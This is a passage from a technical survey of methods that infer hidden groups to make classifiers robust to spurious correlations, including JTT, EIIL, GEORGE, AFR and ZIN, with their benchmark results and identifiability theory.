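Under cross-entropy, the gradient with respect to the correct label's output has size 1 − p, so an example with p = 0.01 has about ten times the influence of one with p = 0.9 (0.99 against 0.10). With q = 0.7, the extra factors of about 0.04 and 0.93 reduce these sizes to 0.04 and 0.09. The badly misclassified example now has less than half the influence of the easy one, so training does little to make the network learn the exceptions.

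For every minibatch, LfF does the following:

1. Update the biased network with generalised cross-entropy.
2. Compute each example's relative difficulty, W = CE_B / (CE_B + CE_D), where CE_B and CE_D are its cross-entropy losses under the biased and the second network.
3. Update the second network with the cross-entropy loss, multiplying each example's loss by W.

If a minority example has a loss of 3.0 under the biased network and 1.0 under the second, its weight is 0.75. A majority example with losses of 0.1 and 0.3 gets a weight of 0.25. LfF never sorts examples into groups, so GroupDRO cannot use its output. Its weights also change throughout training.

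The generalised loss is essential to LfF. On the digits with 99% matching colours, LfF raised accuracy on balanced test data from 50.3% to 74.0%. When Nam and colleagues trained the first network with ordinary cross-entropy instead, accuracy was 49.9%, no better than training a single network. An ordinary network got about half of the minority examples right, whereas the network trained with the generalised loss was close to random guessing on them. A first classifier that has partly learned the core feature can therefore be of no use in training the second.

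On CelebA, LfF raised accuracy on the groups that go against the correlation from 52.5% to 81.2%, compared with 83.4% for GroupDRO with known groups. These figures are averages over groups, so they aren't comparable to worst-group accuracies. LfF did badly on a coloured MNIST with five classes and 99.5% matching colours, where *Correct-N-Contrast* (Zhang, Sohoni and colleagues, 2022) reports an average accuracy of 25.0% and a worst-group accuracy of 0.0%. Nam and colleagues had reported 63.4% on balanced test data for a ten-class version with the same proportion of matching colours. Perhaps LfF needs careful tuning to work when the correlation is this strong.

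### GEORGE: clustering the features within each class

A classifier's errors divide each class into only two sets, the examples it gets right and those it gets wrong. In *No Subclass Left Behind*, Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) looked for groups in the network's internal features instead. They reason that if two groups within a class had the same distribution of features, the classifier would be equally accurate on both, since its prediction depends only on the features. A difference in accuracy therefore means the features separate the groups at least partly, and a larger difference means they separate them more.

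Their method, GEORGE, has five steps:

1. Train a classifier with ERM on the class labels.
2. Take the activations of its last hidden layer for every example, and reduce them to a few dimensions with UMAP, a technique that tries to keep neighbouring points together.
3. Cluster each class separately. The silhouette score, which is high when points lie much closer to their own cluster than to the next one, determines the number of clusters.
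4. Divide the clusters further to find small ones that the previous step missed, and discard those that look spurious.
5. Train a new classifier with GroupDRO, using the clusters as groups, and keep the version with the highest accuracy on its worst validation cluster.

The fourth step is there because standard clustering methods such as k-means often missed small clusters, even well-separated ones, and the classifier frequently does worst on small clusters.

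On Waterbirds, the cluster that best matched waterbirds on land contained at least 91% of them. They made up only about 19% of that cluster, but this is still higher than their 5% share of all waterbirds. Training with these clusters raised worst-group accuracy from 63.3% to 76.2%. Both accuracies come from a validation set weighted to match the training proportions. With the balanced validation set that comes with Waterbirds, and still without group labels, GEORGE reached 83.3%.

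CelebA was much harder. GEORGE raised worst-group accuracy from 40.3% to 53.7%, while GroupDRO with known groups reached 89.3%. (Garg and colleagues list the same GroupDRO figure and credit it to Sagawa and colleagues, but they probably took it from the GEORGE paper.) Blond men made up only 14% of the best-matching cluster. When Sohoni and colleagues clustered features from BiT, a large pretrained image network, instead of the classifier's own, that share rose to 93% and worst-group accuracy rose to 87.3%. On the other datasets, though, the classifier's own features worked better than BiT's. The results depend largely on whether the chosen features separate the groups, and GEORGE has no automatic way to choose them.

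Under strong assumptions, GEORGE provably needs about as much data as training with the true groups. The proof assumes that each group follows its own Gaussian distribution in a feature space available to the method, and that the robust training uses probabilities of group membership instead of hard assignments.

Clustering can find groups that nobody thought to label. In 70% of runs on the ISIC skin-lesion photographs, it split the benign lesions without coloured patches into two kinds of cluster, and in one kind at least 77% of the lesions had needed a biopsy to diagnose. The ERM classifier's area under the ROC curve was 0.957 overall, but 0.875 when the benign lesions were restricted to those that had needed a biopsy. Training with GroupDRO on the clusters did not help with this restricted set (0.876). Finding a group on which a classifier does badly is not enough to improve the classifier,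 especially if the examples are hard for reasons other than a shortcut.

### EIIL: searching for environments that break an invariance

Environment Inference for Invariant Learning (EIIL) starts from a method for data that come in known environments. That method, invariant risk minimisation (IRM), looks for a representation Φ on which one classifier is optimal in every environment. The condition is that examples with the same representation h have the same average label in any two environments:

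E[y | Φ(x) = h, e₁] = E[y | Φ(x) = h, e₂]

To check whether a classifier is optimal in an environment, IRM multiplies the classifier's outputs by a number w and asks whether moving w away from 1 would reduce the loss there. The size of the derivative at w = 1 serves as a penalty, and training tries to make it small. Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, turn this around. They keep a trained classifier fixed and search for the environments that make the penalty as large as possible:

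1. Train a reference classifier, usually with ERM, and fix it.
2. Give each training example i a probability q_i(e) of belonging to environment e. Define the loss in that environment as R_e(w) = (1/N) × the sum of q_i(e) × ℓ(w × Φ(x_i), y_i), where N is the number of examples and Φ(x_i) is now the reference classifier's output.
3. Adjust the probabilities by gradient ascent to maximise the size of the derivative of R_e at w = 1.
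4. Train a new model on the resulting environments with IRM or GroupDRO.

This search should find the minority examples because it separates the reference classifier's errors from its correct predictions. For a two-class problem with the logistic loss, suppose the classifier's output favours the correct label by m. The example then contributes −m × σ(−m) to the derivative of the loss with respect to w, where σ is the logistic function. A correct prediction with m = 2 contributes −0.24, because raising w would lower the loss. A wrong prediction with m = −2 contributes +1.76, because raising w would increase the loss. These opposite signs mean that correct and wrong predictions offset each other when they are in the same environment. The total penalty over two environments is largest when one holds all the errors and the other all the correct predictions, so a complete search produces the same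 split as simply collecting the errors.

Gradient ascent was slow on a dataset as large as CivilComments, so Creager and colleagues used a shortcut that groups examples by the reference classifier's confidence and then divides each set by label. The two resulting environments were the classifier's errors and its correct predictions. Creager and colleagues also prove that if the reference classifier uses only the spurious attribute, separating majority from minority examples violates the invariance condition as much as possible.

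In ColorMNIST, changing the amount of label noise changes which feature the reference classifier learns. At the standard level of 25%, ERM relies on colour, and a classifier based on shape can reach at most 75% test accuracy. EIIL followed by IRM reached 68.4%, compared with 65.5% for IRM with the environments supplied with the dataset and 13.8% for ERM. When fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong, shape became the better predictor, ERM learned it, and EIIL failed. EIIL worked well at every noise level when the reference was a hand-written classifier that used only colour, so the failure came from the ERM reference classifier rather than from the inference step.

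On Waterbirds, a partly trained reference classifier produced better environments than a fully trained one. GroupDRO with the better environments reached 78.7% worst-group accuracy, compared with 60.3% for ERM and 84.6% for GroupDRO with known groups.

### Just Train Twice: stopping early and repeating the errors

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, use the errors directly. Just Train Twice (JTT) works as follows:

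1. Train a classifier with ERM for T steps, and stop.
2. Collect the training examples that it misclassifies. These form the error set E.
3. Train a second classifier from the beginning on a dataset in which every example in E appears λ times and every other example once.

The second classifier minimises

λ × (sum of the losses in E) + (sum of the losses outside E)

With λ = 1, this is ordinary training. Unlike LfF, JTT computes the error set once and then leaves it alone.

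T is difficult to choose. A classifier that has barely started training misclassifies examples of every kind, so its errors are little guide to the spurious attribute. A classifier trained for too long can memorise the whole training set, as happened when Sagawa and colleagues trained one for 300 passes on Waterbirds. Its error set is then empty and cannot help the second classifier in JTT. When Liu and colleagues varied T from 20 to 100 passes on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was high between 40 and 60 and fell on either side. They chose T, λ and the other settings on a group-labelled validation set, and the results are far worse without one, as a later section describes. XRM, which also has its own section, addresses memorisation by changing labels during training.

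Liu and colleagues report how often each group appears in the error set. Their figures and the group sizes give a rough estimate of what the set contained on Waterbirds, about 260 images in total. The last column shows the make-up of the second training set if λ were 50, a value chosen here as an example.

| Group | Proportion of the group in the error set | Share of the error set | Share of the original training set | Share after repeating errors 50 times |
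|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | 87.5% | 19% | 1.2% | 14% |
| Landbirds on water | 37% | 27% | 3.8% | 20% |
| Waterbirds on water | 13% | 53% | 22.0% | 44% |
| Landbirds on land | 0.1% | 1% | 73.0% | 21% |

Only about 46% of the images in the error set belong to a minority group. Under Garg and colleagues' formula, that purity corresponds to an ε of about 0.06, so the error set should contain 94% of all minority images. It actually contains about half of them, because most landbirds on water are missing. The assumption of a single error rate fails because the classes are unequal in size. The first classifier tends to predict "landbird", the more common class, so it correctly classifies many landbirds on water despite the background and misclassifies some waterbirds on water.

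This impurity is useful. When Liu and colleagues removed all the waterbirds on water from the error set, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7%, because repeating these images had been correcting the class imbalance. The effect is probably larger on CelebA, where about three quarters of the error set is blond women, who fit the usual correlation between gender and hair colour. Some of JTT's gain there may come from balancing hair colour, which Yang and colleagues found to help a great deal without any information about gender.

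Replacing every image in the error set that JTT repeats with a random image from the same group lowered worst-group accuracy by only 0.7 points, to 86.0%, so the mixture of groups matters, not the particular images the first classifier got wrong. Updating the error set while training the second classifier gave a worst-group accuracy of 77.1% with an update every 10 passes and 88.6% with one every 50. Frequent updates may do worse because the second classifier's errors no longer reflect the spurious attribute once it has begun to learn to recognize the birds.

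Frequent updates also make JTT resemble the older CVaR DRO, which minimises the average loss over the highest-loss fraction of the data throughout training. CVaR DRO scored 75.9% on Waterbirds. The share of waterbirds on land among its highest-loss examples varied between about 1% and 10% during training, compared with a steady 19% in JTT's error set.

### Correct-n-Contrast: comparing examples with different predictions

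Repeating the errors changes how often the second classifier sees each group, but it does not directly tell the classifier to ignore the background. Zhang and colleagues use the first classifier's predictions to choose pairs of examples that make this point. Their method, Correct-n-Contrast (CnC), goes through these steps:

1. Train a first classifier with ERM, using strong regularisation or early stopping so that it does not memorise the labels. Record its prediction for each example, or cluster its features and record the cluster instead. Clustering worked better.
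2. Pick an anchor example. Its positives are examples with the same class but a different recorded prediction, and its negatives are examples with a different class but the same prediction.
3. Train a second network to place the anchor's representation near the positives and away from the negatives, while also classifying all of them correctly.

Suppose the anchor is a waterbird on water that the first classifier labeled correctly. A positive could be a waterbird on land that it misclassified as a landbird, and a negative could be a landbird on water that it misclassified as a waterbird. The anchor shares only the kind of bird with the positive and only the background with the negative, so a network that relied on the background would place the anchor closer to the negative.

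With z for the anchor's representation, z⁺ for a positive and z⁻ for a negative, all scaled to length 1, the contrastive loss for one positive is

−log [ exp(z·z⁺ / τ) / (sum over positives of exp(z·z⁺ / τ) + sum over negatives of exp(z·z⁻ / τ)) ]

The constant τ controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the most similar examples. Training minimises λ times the average of this loss plus (1 − λ) times the ordinary cross-entropy. Zhang and colleagues also prove that, for each class, the gap between worst-group and average loss is at most a constant times the largest average distance between the representations of its groups, plus a term that shrinks as the groups grow. Bringing these representations closer together therefore limits the worst group's loss, provided that the average loss stays low.

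Most of CnC's benefit comes from how it chooses contrastive pairs. On Waterbirds, CnC reached 88.5% worst-group accuracy. An ordinary contrastive loss that did not use the first classifier's predictions reached 62.3%, about the same as ERM.

To test how well CnC works with poor predictions, Zhang and colleagues started from the true colours in their coloured MNIST and replaced some of them at random. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent.

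| Colours replaced | JTT | CnC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.4 | 80.6 |
| 1% | 70.2 | 76.5 |
| 10% | 53.8 | 61.3 |
| 25% | 43.6 | 53.2 |

Colour matches the class in 99.5% of these training images, so even a small share of wrong guesses outnumbers the minority images. By the reasoning behind the purity formula, minority images make up well under half of the error set when 1% of the colours are replaced, and about one in twenty when 10% are replaced. CnC loses less accuracy than JTT, but both lose a lot.

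For Waterbirds, they report that the first classifier's predictions matched the background in 94.7% of cases, which they describe as imperfect but sufficient. If they measured this on the training images, the figure is little evidence that the classifier follows the background, because a classifier that always identified the bird correctly would also match the background in 95% of cases. Only agreement on the minority images can show whether a classifier follows the background.

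### Automatic feature reweighting: using errors on held-out data

EIIL, JTT and CnC all depend on stopping or restraining the first classifier before it memorises the minority examples. *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting* (Qiu, Potapczynski et al., 2023) avoids this problem by evaluating the classifier on held-out examples, where even a network that has memorised its training set does badly on the minority.

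Automatic feature reweighting (AFR) combines this idea with the last-layer retraining of Kirichenko and colleagues:

1. Split the training data at random, with 80% for training the network and 20% for reweighting.
2. Train the network with ERM on the first part until it converges.
3. For each example i in the second part, record p_i, the probability that the network gives to the correct label.
4. Give the example a weight proportional to β_y × exp(−γ × p_i), where β_y is one divided by the number of examples in its class.
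5. Retrain only the last layer on the second part with these weights, adding a penalty for moving far from the original layer.

The constant γ controls how much extra weight goes to badly predicted examples. With γ = 0, the method only balances the classes. With γ = 4.4, an example with p = 0.05 gets about 63 times the weight of one with p = 0.99 in the same class. At this value, each of the four Waterbirds groups carries between 15% and 31% of the total weight, compared with 1.2% to 73% in the raw data. Any value of γ up to 30 performed considerably better than ERM.

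AFR reached a worst-group accuracy of 90.4% on Waterbirds, even though the reweighting part of the data contains only about 11 waterbirds on land, if the random split keeps the proportions. On average, AFR takes 6% longer than ordinary training, compared with 205% longer for JTT and 550% longer for CnC. It uses the same network for every setting of γ, so tuning γ only requires retraining the last layer.

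On CelebA, AFR reached just 82.0%. Qiu and colleagues found that this was because the network does poorly on both blond men and blond women, and there are more than ten times as many blond women. A small γ gives blond men too little weight, while a large one gives blond women so much that accuracy on other groups drops. They then trained a neural network to find the best possible weights from the first classifier's predictions and the class labels, but it could not balance the groups either. With balanced weights computed from the true groups, retraining the last layer reached 86%. Any method that reweights CelebA using only the first classifier's predictions and the labels, including JTT, therefore faces the same limit as AFR.

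### The original results

The table gives worst-group test accuracies, in per cent, from the papers that introduced the methods, except for LfF. The LfF paper did not report worst-group accuracy, so its figures come from Liu and colleagues.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Human group labels used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LfF | 78.0 | 77.2 | 70.2 | 58.8 | Validation set |
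| GEORGE | 76.2 | 53.7 | – | – | None |
| EIIL | 78.7 | – | – | 67.0 | Validation set on CivilComments; settings from earlier work on Waterbirds |
| JTT | 86.7 | 81.1 | 72.6 | 69.3 | Validation set |
| CnC | 88.5 | 88.8 | – | 68.9 | Validation set |
| AFR | 90.4 | 82.0 | 73.4 | 68.7 | Validation set |

None of these methods uses group labels to train the final classifier, but all except GEORGE use them to choose settings. GEORGE's low scores are therefore not directly comparable with the others'.

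The baselines differ as well. EIIL's 78.7% on Waterbirds is well below JTT's 86.7%, but its baselines are also lower. Creager and colleagues list 60.3% for ERM and 84.6% for GroupDRO with known groups, while Liu and colleagues list 72.6% and 91.4%. EIIL and JTT each close about three quarters of the gap between their own two baselines. CnC and AFR each close about 95% of theirs, although Qiu and colleagues took AFR's Waterbirds baselines from earlier papers.

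Liu and colleagues acknowledge that balancing the class labels on CivilComments does about as well as GroupDRO, so JTT's worst-group accuracy of 69.3% is weak evidence that its error set identifies the demographic groups. CnC's worst-group accuracy was similar, but its average accuracy was 81.7%, about ten points below ERM's.

Later papers report different figures for EIIL on Waterbirds. Zhang and colleagues measured 77.2%, close to the original figure, while Garg and colleagues list 87.3% from earlier work. This ten-point difference for one method is almost as large as the range from EIIL to AFR in the table above.

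## What a useful partition must contain, and why the data alone cannot settle it

EIIL failed on ColorMNIST when label noise was low, and a more accurate reference classifier would not have helped, because shape then predicted the label better than color did. Theory from 2021 and 2022 explains this failure by showing that inputs and labels alone do not determine which feature is the core one. The same work describes what a partition must contain for the second stage to succeed.

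### The condition on environments

The equality that EIIL uses to test a classifier's representation also serves as a requirement on the partition. With Y for the label, E for the environment and the core feature in place of the representation, it becomes

P(Y | core, E = e₁) = P(Y | core, E = e₂)

In other words, among examples with the same core feature, the environment must carry no further information about the label.

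A useful partition must change the spurious attribute's relation to the label while keeping the core feature's relation the same. Sorting examples by label violates the second condition. In ColorMNIST, a digit with the shape of class 1 has label 1 with probability 75% because of label noise. If one environment holds every example labelled 1 and the other holds the rest, that probability becomes 100% in the first and 0% in the second. Shape then looks unstable, so IRM may discard it. A random split keeps shape's relation to the label the same, but it is useless because colour's relation doesn't change either.

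Checking the condition directly means comparing the labels of examples with the same core feature across environments, which requires already knowing the core feature. The inputs do not reveal it either. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026), a paper on choosing which unlabelled examples to label, points out that core and spurious features are equally useful for modelling the inputs.

### Two processes that produce the same data

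Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, show that labels do not resolve this ambiguity. Their example has two binary features, which can stand for shape and colour, and a binary label. The data come from two environments of equal size, and two different processes could have produced them:

- **Process A:** Shape is the core feature and agrees with the label 75% of the time in both environments. Colour agrees 80% of the time in the first and 90% in the second. This is how ColorMNIST works.
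- **Process B:** Colour is the core feature and agrees with the label 85% of the time in both environments. Shape agrees 80% of the time in the first and 70% in the second.

Within each environment, the two features agree with the label independently of each other. Under process A, for example, both agree with it in 0.75 × 0.80 = 60% of the first environment. The table gives the percentage for every combination.

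| Features that agree with the label | A, first | A, second | A, pooled | B, first | B, second | B, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 60.0 | 67.5 | 63.75 | 68.0 | 59.5 | 63.75 |
| Shape only | 15.0 | 7.5 | 11.25 | 12.0 | 10.5 | 11.25 |
| Colour only | 20.0 | 22.5 | 21.25 | 17.0 | 25.5 | 21.25 |
| Neither | 5.0 | 2.5 | 3.75 | 3.0 | 4.5 | 3.75 |

The two pooled columns are identical, so a learning algorithm that receives only the pooled data has no basis for choosing shape under process A and colour under process B. More data from the same mixture would not help. Marking the environments makes the choice easy, because only one feature has a constant rate of agreement across them.

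Lin and colleagues also used real digits to build a version of process B, a dataset they called MCOLOR. In each dataset's test data, the spurious feature agrees with the label only 10% of the time. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

| Method | ColorMNIST (shape is core) | MCOLOR (colour is core) |
|---|---|---|
| ERM given only the core feature | 72.1 | 85.0 |
| ERM | 14.5 | 80.1 |
| IRM with the true environments | 66.4 | 84.7 |
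| EIIL | 67.2 | 17.8 |
| LfF | 21.2 | 74.2 |

EIIL fails on MCOLOR for the same reason that it succeeds on ColorMNIST. Colour is the better predictor in both training sets, so the reference classifier relies on it and makes its errors where colour and label disagree. Separating those examples from the rest makes colour look unstable, while shape still agrees with the label about 75% of the time in both groups. EIIL therefore keeps shape, which is the right choice for ColorMNIST but not for MCOLOR. Its training accuracies, 72.5% and 74.0%, do not reveal the failure.

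The general theorem covers any such mixture of environments. For every process that could have produced the pooled data, another process could have produced the same data with some of the first one's spurious features among its core features. No method can therefore work on every dataset, though one may succeed on a particular dataset if its assumptions fit. Lin and colleagues argue that the existing methods succeed in this way, since EIIL, LfF and JTT need a first classifier that relies heavily or entirely on the spurious attribute.

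### ZIN: partitioning by outside information

ZIN, the method in the same paper, adds a variable Z that accompanies each example, such as the time or place of a photograph. A function ρ converts Z into probabilities of belonging to each of K environments. Training then solves

min over Φ, ω of max over ρ, ω₁ … ω_K of R(ω, Φ) + λ × (sum over k of [R_k(ω, Φ) − R_k(ω_k, Φ)])

Here R is the average loss of a classifier ω on a representation Φ, and R_k is the loss in environment k. The classifier ω_k is specific to environment k, so the difference in brackets measures how much a separate classifier would reduce the loss there. If Φ contains colour, and colour is more reliable in one environment than another, this reduction is positive. Training adjusts ρ to make these reductions large, and Φ and ω to make the whole expression small.

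ZIN identifies the core features if Z meets two conditions. Lin and colleagues state them using entropy, H, which measures the remaining uncertainty about the label.

1. H(Y | core, ρ(Z)) = H(Y | core) for every possible ρ. No partition based on Z may add information about the label beyond what the core feature provides.
2. For every spurious feature s, some ρ makes H(Y | s) − H(Y | s, ρ(Z)) at least as large as a positive constant. Some partition must expose each spurious feature as unstable.

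Suppose Z reveals the true environment in process A. Given shape, the uncertainty about the label is 0.811 bits in both environments, so Z removes none of it. Given colour, the uncertainty is 0.610 bits in the pooled data but averages 0.595 bits once the environment is known. This difference of about 0.015 bits satisfies the second condition, though a small sample could easily obscure it.

The guarantee also assumes that the classifiers are flexible enough, that every feature adds some information about the label, and that adding another feature does not cancel the penalty for a spurious one. For a suitable λ, the best solution then uses exactly the core features. Both conditions are necessary as well as sufficient, given similar assumptions. The proofs cover selecting features and learning linear combinations of them, but not deep networks that learn arbitrary features.

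Lin and colleagues note that the first condition fails if ρ can depend freely on the label, as it can when EIIL assigns each example its own probability. One of the available partitions then sorts the examples by label. ZIN's search can pick any available ρ, so all of them must be safe. A method that uses one fixed split needs only that split to be safe, so a partition based on labels can still be suitable.

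Choosing Z takes some knowledge of how the data arose, because Z must not directly cause the label or result from it. In a land-cover experiment, Lin and colleagues trained on satellite data from outside Africa and tested on data from Africa. ZIN reached 66.1% accuracy with location as Z and 62.5% with climate variables, compared with 64.8% for EIIL and 58.3% for ERM. They attribute the weaker climate result to a violation of the first condition, since climate is directly informative about land cover.

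They also trained classifiers to recognise smiling in CelebA, with gender as the spurious attribute. Worst-case test accuracy was 47.6% for ERM and 50.5% for EIIL. ZIN reached 47.6% with one other annotated attribute as Z, 63.5% with four and 67.3% with seven, while IRM with gender labels reached 75.0%. One of the seven attributes, high cheekbones, probably violates the first condition, because smiling raises the cheeks. All seven are human annotations, so ZIN still required labelling here, but it did not require anyone to identify gender as the spurious attribute.

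### Finding that information in the inputs

*Provably Invariant Learning without Domain Information* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2023) replaces the first condition with one that can be checked. Its method, TIVA, searches the inputs for features that are independent of the label and uses them to partition the data.

The argument depends on treating the core features as the direct causes of the label and on two standard assumptions about causal graphs. The first, faithfulness, rules out independence that arises only because causal influences cancel out, so a feature that is independent of the label cannot be one of its effects. The second, the Markov property, means that once the label's direct causes are fixed, the label is independent of everything that is not its effect. A feature independent of the label therefore satisfies ZIN's first condition.

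The second condition still has to hold, so the discovered features must be related to how the spurious attribute behaves. If each ColorMNIST image carried a mark showing its environment, TIVA could use that mark, which would be independent of the label but related to how reliable colour is. The ordinary dataset has no such mark. TIVA assumes that the inputs contain suitable information, so it does not contradict the impossibility result.

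Faithfulness is a stronger assumption than it may appear. If the two labels are equally common in the pooled data above, whether shape and colour match is independent of the label. But among digits of the same shape, whether the two match determines the colour, which helps predict the label. A partition based on this match violates the first condition under process A. Selecting from the existing features avoids this problem, because shape and colour each predict the label on their own. A network that learns new features could construct one that encodes the match, and this feature would pass TIVA's independence test.

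TIVA's experimental results are mixed. On land cover, it reached 68.3%, slightly above ZIN. On CelebA, the version that learns features had a worst-case accuracy of 60.3%, but the version that selects features had only 45.7%, below ERM. The version that selects features was also tested on six simulated datasets whose spurious correlation changed over time, and it came within six points of ZIN on four of them. On the hardest dataset, where the correlation changed least and the core feature was less reliable, it scored 34.8%, compared with 64.7% for ZIN and 59.4% for EIIL.

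### Falsity exposure and label balance

ZIN's conditions apply to a family of possible partitions. *When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) gives two criteria that a particular set of inferred groups must meet to be good enough for invariance training.

**Falsity exposure** requires the groups to reveal every spurious correlation. Any function of the spurious features that has the same relation to the label in every group must be unrelated to the label. Otherwise, invariance training does not penalize using that function, and the best solution under the training objective uses it alongside the core feature.

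**Label balance** requires the labels to appear in the same proportions in every group. Suppose that core and spurious features are independent given the label, as Chen and colleagues assume, and that a group g depends only on the spurious features and the label. Bayes' theorem then gives

P(y | core, g) ∝ P(y | core) × P(g | y)

If P(g | y) differs between labels, the second factor makes the core feature's relation to the label vary across groups, unless the core feature completely determines the label. Label balance is therefore a version of the earlier condition on environments that can be checked using only labels and groups.

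In ColorMNIST, the split into majority and minority examples meets both criteria. It can fail when the spurious feature has two parts. Suppose the background of a bird photograph agrees with the label in 95% of images and a photographer's watermark agrees in 80%, and that the two are independent given the label. For 1,000 images with equally common labels, the expected counts are:

| | Watermark agrees | Watermark disagrees | Agreement rate of the watermark |
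|---|---|---|---|
| Background agrees (majority) | 760 | 190 | 80% |
| Background disagrees (minority) | 40 | 10 | 80% |

A reference classifier that uses only these two cues follows the background whenever they conflict, because the background is more reliable. It therefore misclassifies the 50 images in the second row. Putting those images in a separate group makes the background unstable but leaves the watermark equally reliable in both groups. Chen and colleagues prove that, in this situation, the split violates falsity exposure and the best classifier under invariance training depends on the watermark. GroupDRO has the same difficulty, because reweighting the groups cannot change the watermark's agreement rate if that rate is the same in every group.

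To test this, Chen and colleagues gave MNIST digits two spurious features, a colour and a patch. Label noise limited a classifier based on shape to about 75% accuracy. IRM with a perfect majority/minority split reached 63.9% test accuracy, even though Chen and colleagues chose the model using data from the test distribution. With groups that satisfied both criteria, IRM reached 70.2%. Unbalancing the labels in those groups reduced accuracy to 59.4%.

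Their method, SCILL, infers groups from a reference classifier's predictions instead of its errors. It repeatedly splits the data at the median prediction until the predictions no longer differ significantly between the classes within a group. If the reference classifier used only the background in Waterbirds, SCILL would put images with water in one group and images with land in the other. The background would then be constant within each group, so it could not predict the label there. But the labels within each group would be badly unbalanced, since most images with water show waterbirds and very few images with land do.

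SCILL corrects this by weighting each example by P(y) / P(y | g), the label's overall share divided by its share within the group. In the water group, waterbirds get a weight of about 0.27 and landbirds about 5.2. On the digits with two spurious features, SCILL with IRM reached 67.5% and EIIL with IRM reached 63.6%.

Chen and colleagues also trained on MNLI and tested on HANS, a dataset designed so that sentences sharing many words do not necessarily entail one another. The ratio of one class to the other was 2.87 in EIIL's first group and 0.17 in its second. Correcting this imbalance alone did not help, giving 63.9% accuracy compared with 66.4% for plain EIIL. SCILL reached 68.7%, but only 65.9% without the weights. These differences are modest compared with the variation between runs, which had a standard deviation of 3.0 points for ERM.

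All of this depends on core and spurious features being independent given the label, which Chen and colleagues call their most central assumption. It could easily be false for real photographs. For example, if ducks mostly appear on ponds and gulls mostly at sea, shape and background are related even among waterbirds.

More environments can expose more spurious features. *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (2025) gives synthetic examples where two environments leave two candidate sets of core features and a third environment rules one out. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a linear model with Gaussian features. In this model, no amount of data identifies the core features if the spurious features relate to the label in the same way in every environment. The paper's guarantee requires the differences between environments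 to cover every spurious direction, which takes at least m + 1 environments for m directions. A two-way split therefore covers only one direction, although more structured data may need fewer environments.

Even with suitable environments, finding the core feature may take too much computation to be practical. Zhou, Li and colleagues construct datasets on which exhaustive search finds the core feature from a moderate number of samples, but no efficient algorithm can if an unproven assumption about computational hardness holds. They suggest measuring how much each feature's correlation with the label varies between environments before concluding that the training method is at fault. That measurement is less informative for inferred environments. If the first classifier's errors define the split, the feature it relied on will have a strongly varying correlation with the label whether it is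 core or spurious, as colour does in both ColorMNIST and MCOLOR.

### GroupDRO on groups that mix majority and minority examples

GroupDRO has no invariance penalty. It changes the weights of whole groups, so it can break a spurious correlation only if some weighting of the groups does so. Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Examining and Combating Spurious Features under Distribution Shift*, give an example in which none does. The spurious attribute S and the label Y are binary, and the two groups have these labels:

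| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| S = 0 | Half Y = 0, half Y = 1 | All Y = 0 |
| S = 1 | All Y = 1 | Half Y = 0, half Y = 1 |

The examples with S = 1 and Y = 0 contradict the correlation, and they are all in group 2. Raising that group's weight also raises the weight of its examples with S = 0 and Y = 0, which reinforce the correlation. If both values of S are equally common in each group, and group 2 has weight q, then

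P(Y = 1 | S = 1) = 1 − q/2

P(Y = 1 | S = 0) = (1 − q)/2

The difference is always 1/2, so S remains equally informative whatever weight GroupDRO chooses.

Zhou, Ma and colleagues built a similar partition of CelebA. Their first group contains 65,487 dark-haired men and no blond men, along with equal numbers of blond and dark-haired women. The second contains 48,749 dark-haired women and no blond women, along with equal numbers of blond and dark-haired men. They mixed the groups in MultiNLI similarly. They grouped the tweets in FDCL18, which have labels such as "abusive" and "spam", by dialect alone instead of by dialect and label. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent, measured on the correct groups.

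| Dataset | ERM | GroupDRO, correct groups | GroupDRO, mixed groups | GC-DRO, mixed groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 40.1 | 86.1 | 42.9 | 82.9 |
| MultiNLI | 70.8 | 77.9 | 69.7 | 75.3 |
| FDCL18 | 34.3 | 56.0 | 35.2 | 48.4 |

With mixed groups, GroupDRO does about as well as ERM. The last column is group-conditional DRO (GC-DRO), Zhou, Ma and colleagues' own method, which also adjusts weights inside each group. About once per pass over the data, it raises the weights of the highest-loss examples in each group, choosing a smaller fraction in larger groups. GC-DRO recovers most of the lost accuracy on CelebA, though they chose its settings on a validation set with the correct groups.

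The CelebA and MultiNLI partitions were designed to be difficult, so the collapse there is worse than ordinary inference errors would usually cause. The test with automatic clustering is closer to practice. It divided the tweets into eight clusters by meaning. GroupDRO on these clusters scored 32.8%, no better than ERM. GC-DRO scored 45.1%, but its average accuracy was about nine points below ERM's.

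A partition can be useful even if its groups mix minority and majority examples, as long as raising a group's weight does not strengthen the spurious correlation elsewhere. Within a class, reweighting the inferred groups cannot raise the minority's share above its share of the group where it is most concentrated. On Waterbirds, waterbirds on land made up about 19% of the GEORGE cluster that best matched them. If no other cluster had a higher share, GroupDRO could raise their share of the waterbirds from 5% to at most 19%, while balancing the backgrounds within that class would take 50%. GEORGE still improved worst-group accuracy by 13 points.

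### When the feature learned first is the spurious one

Two-stage methods avoid the impossibility result by assuming that the feature a network learns first is the spurious one. This is plausible on datasets such as Waterbirds, where the spurious attribute is easy to learn and nearly always agrees with the label.

Recent theory supports part of the assumption. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* gives a condition for a spurious feature to dominate, but its proof treats the network as nearly linear in its parameters. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) avoid this simplification in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*. They note that JTT relies on the spurious feature being learned faster, which had lacked theoretical justification, and they prove that this happens for a two-layer network on one kind of data.

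Each input in their model is a list of d values, all +1 or −1. The label depends on whether the first two values differ, so neither predicts it alone. The third value is the spurious feature and agrees with the label with probability 1 − λ, where λ is the minority share. Training goes through two main phases:

1. The weights on both features grow exponentially, but the spurious feature has a large head start because it is useful by itself. The network soon predicts almost entirely from the spurious feature.
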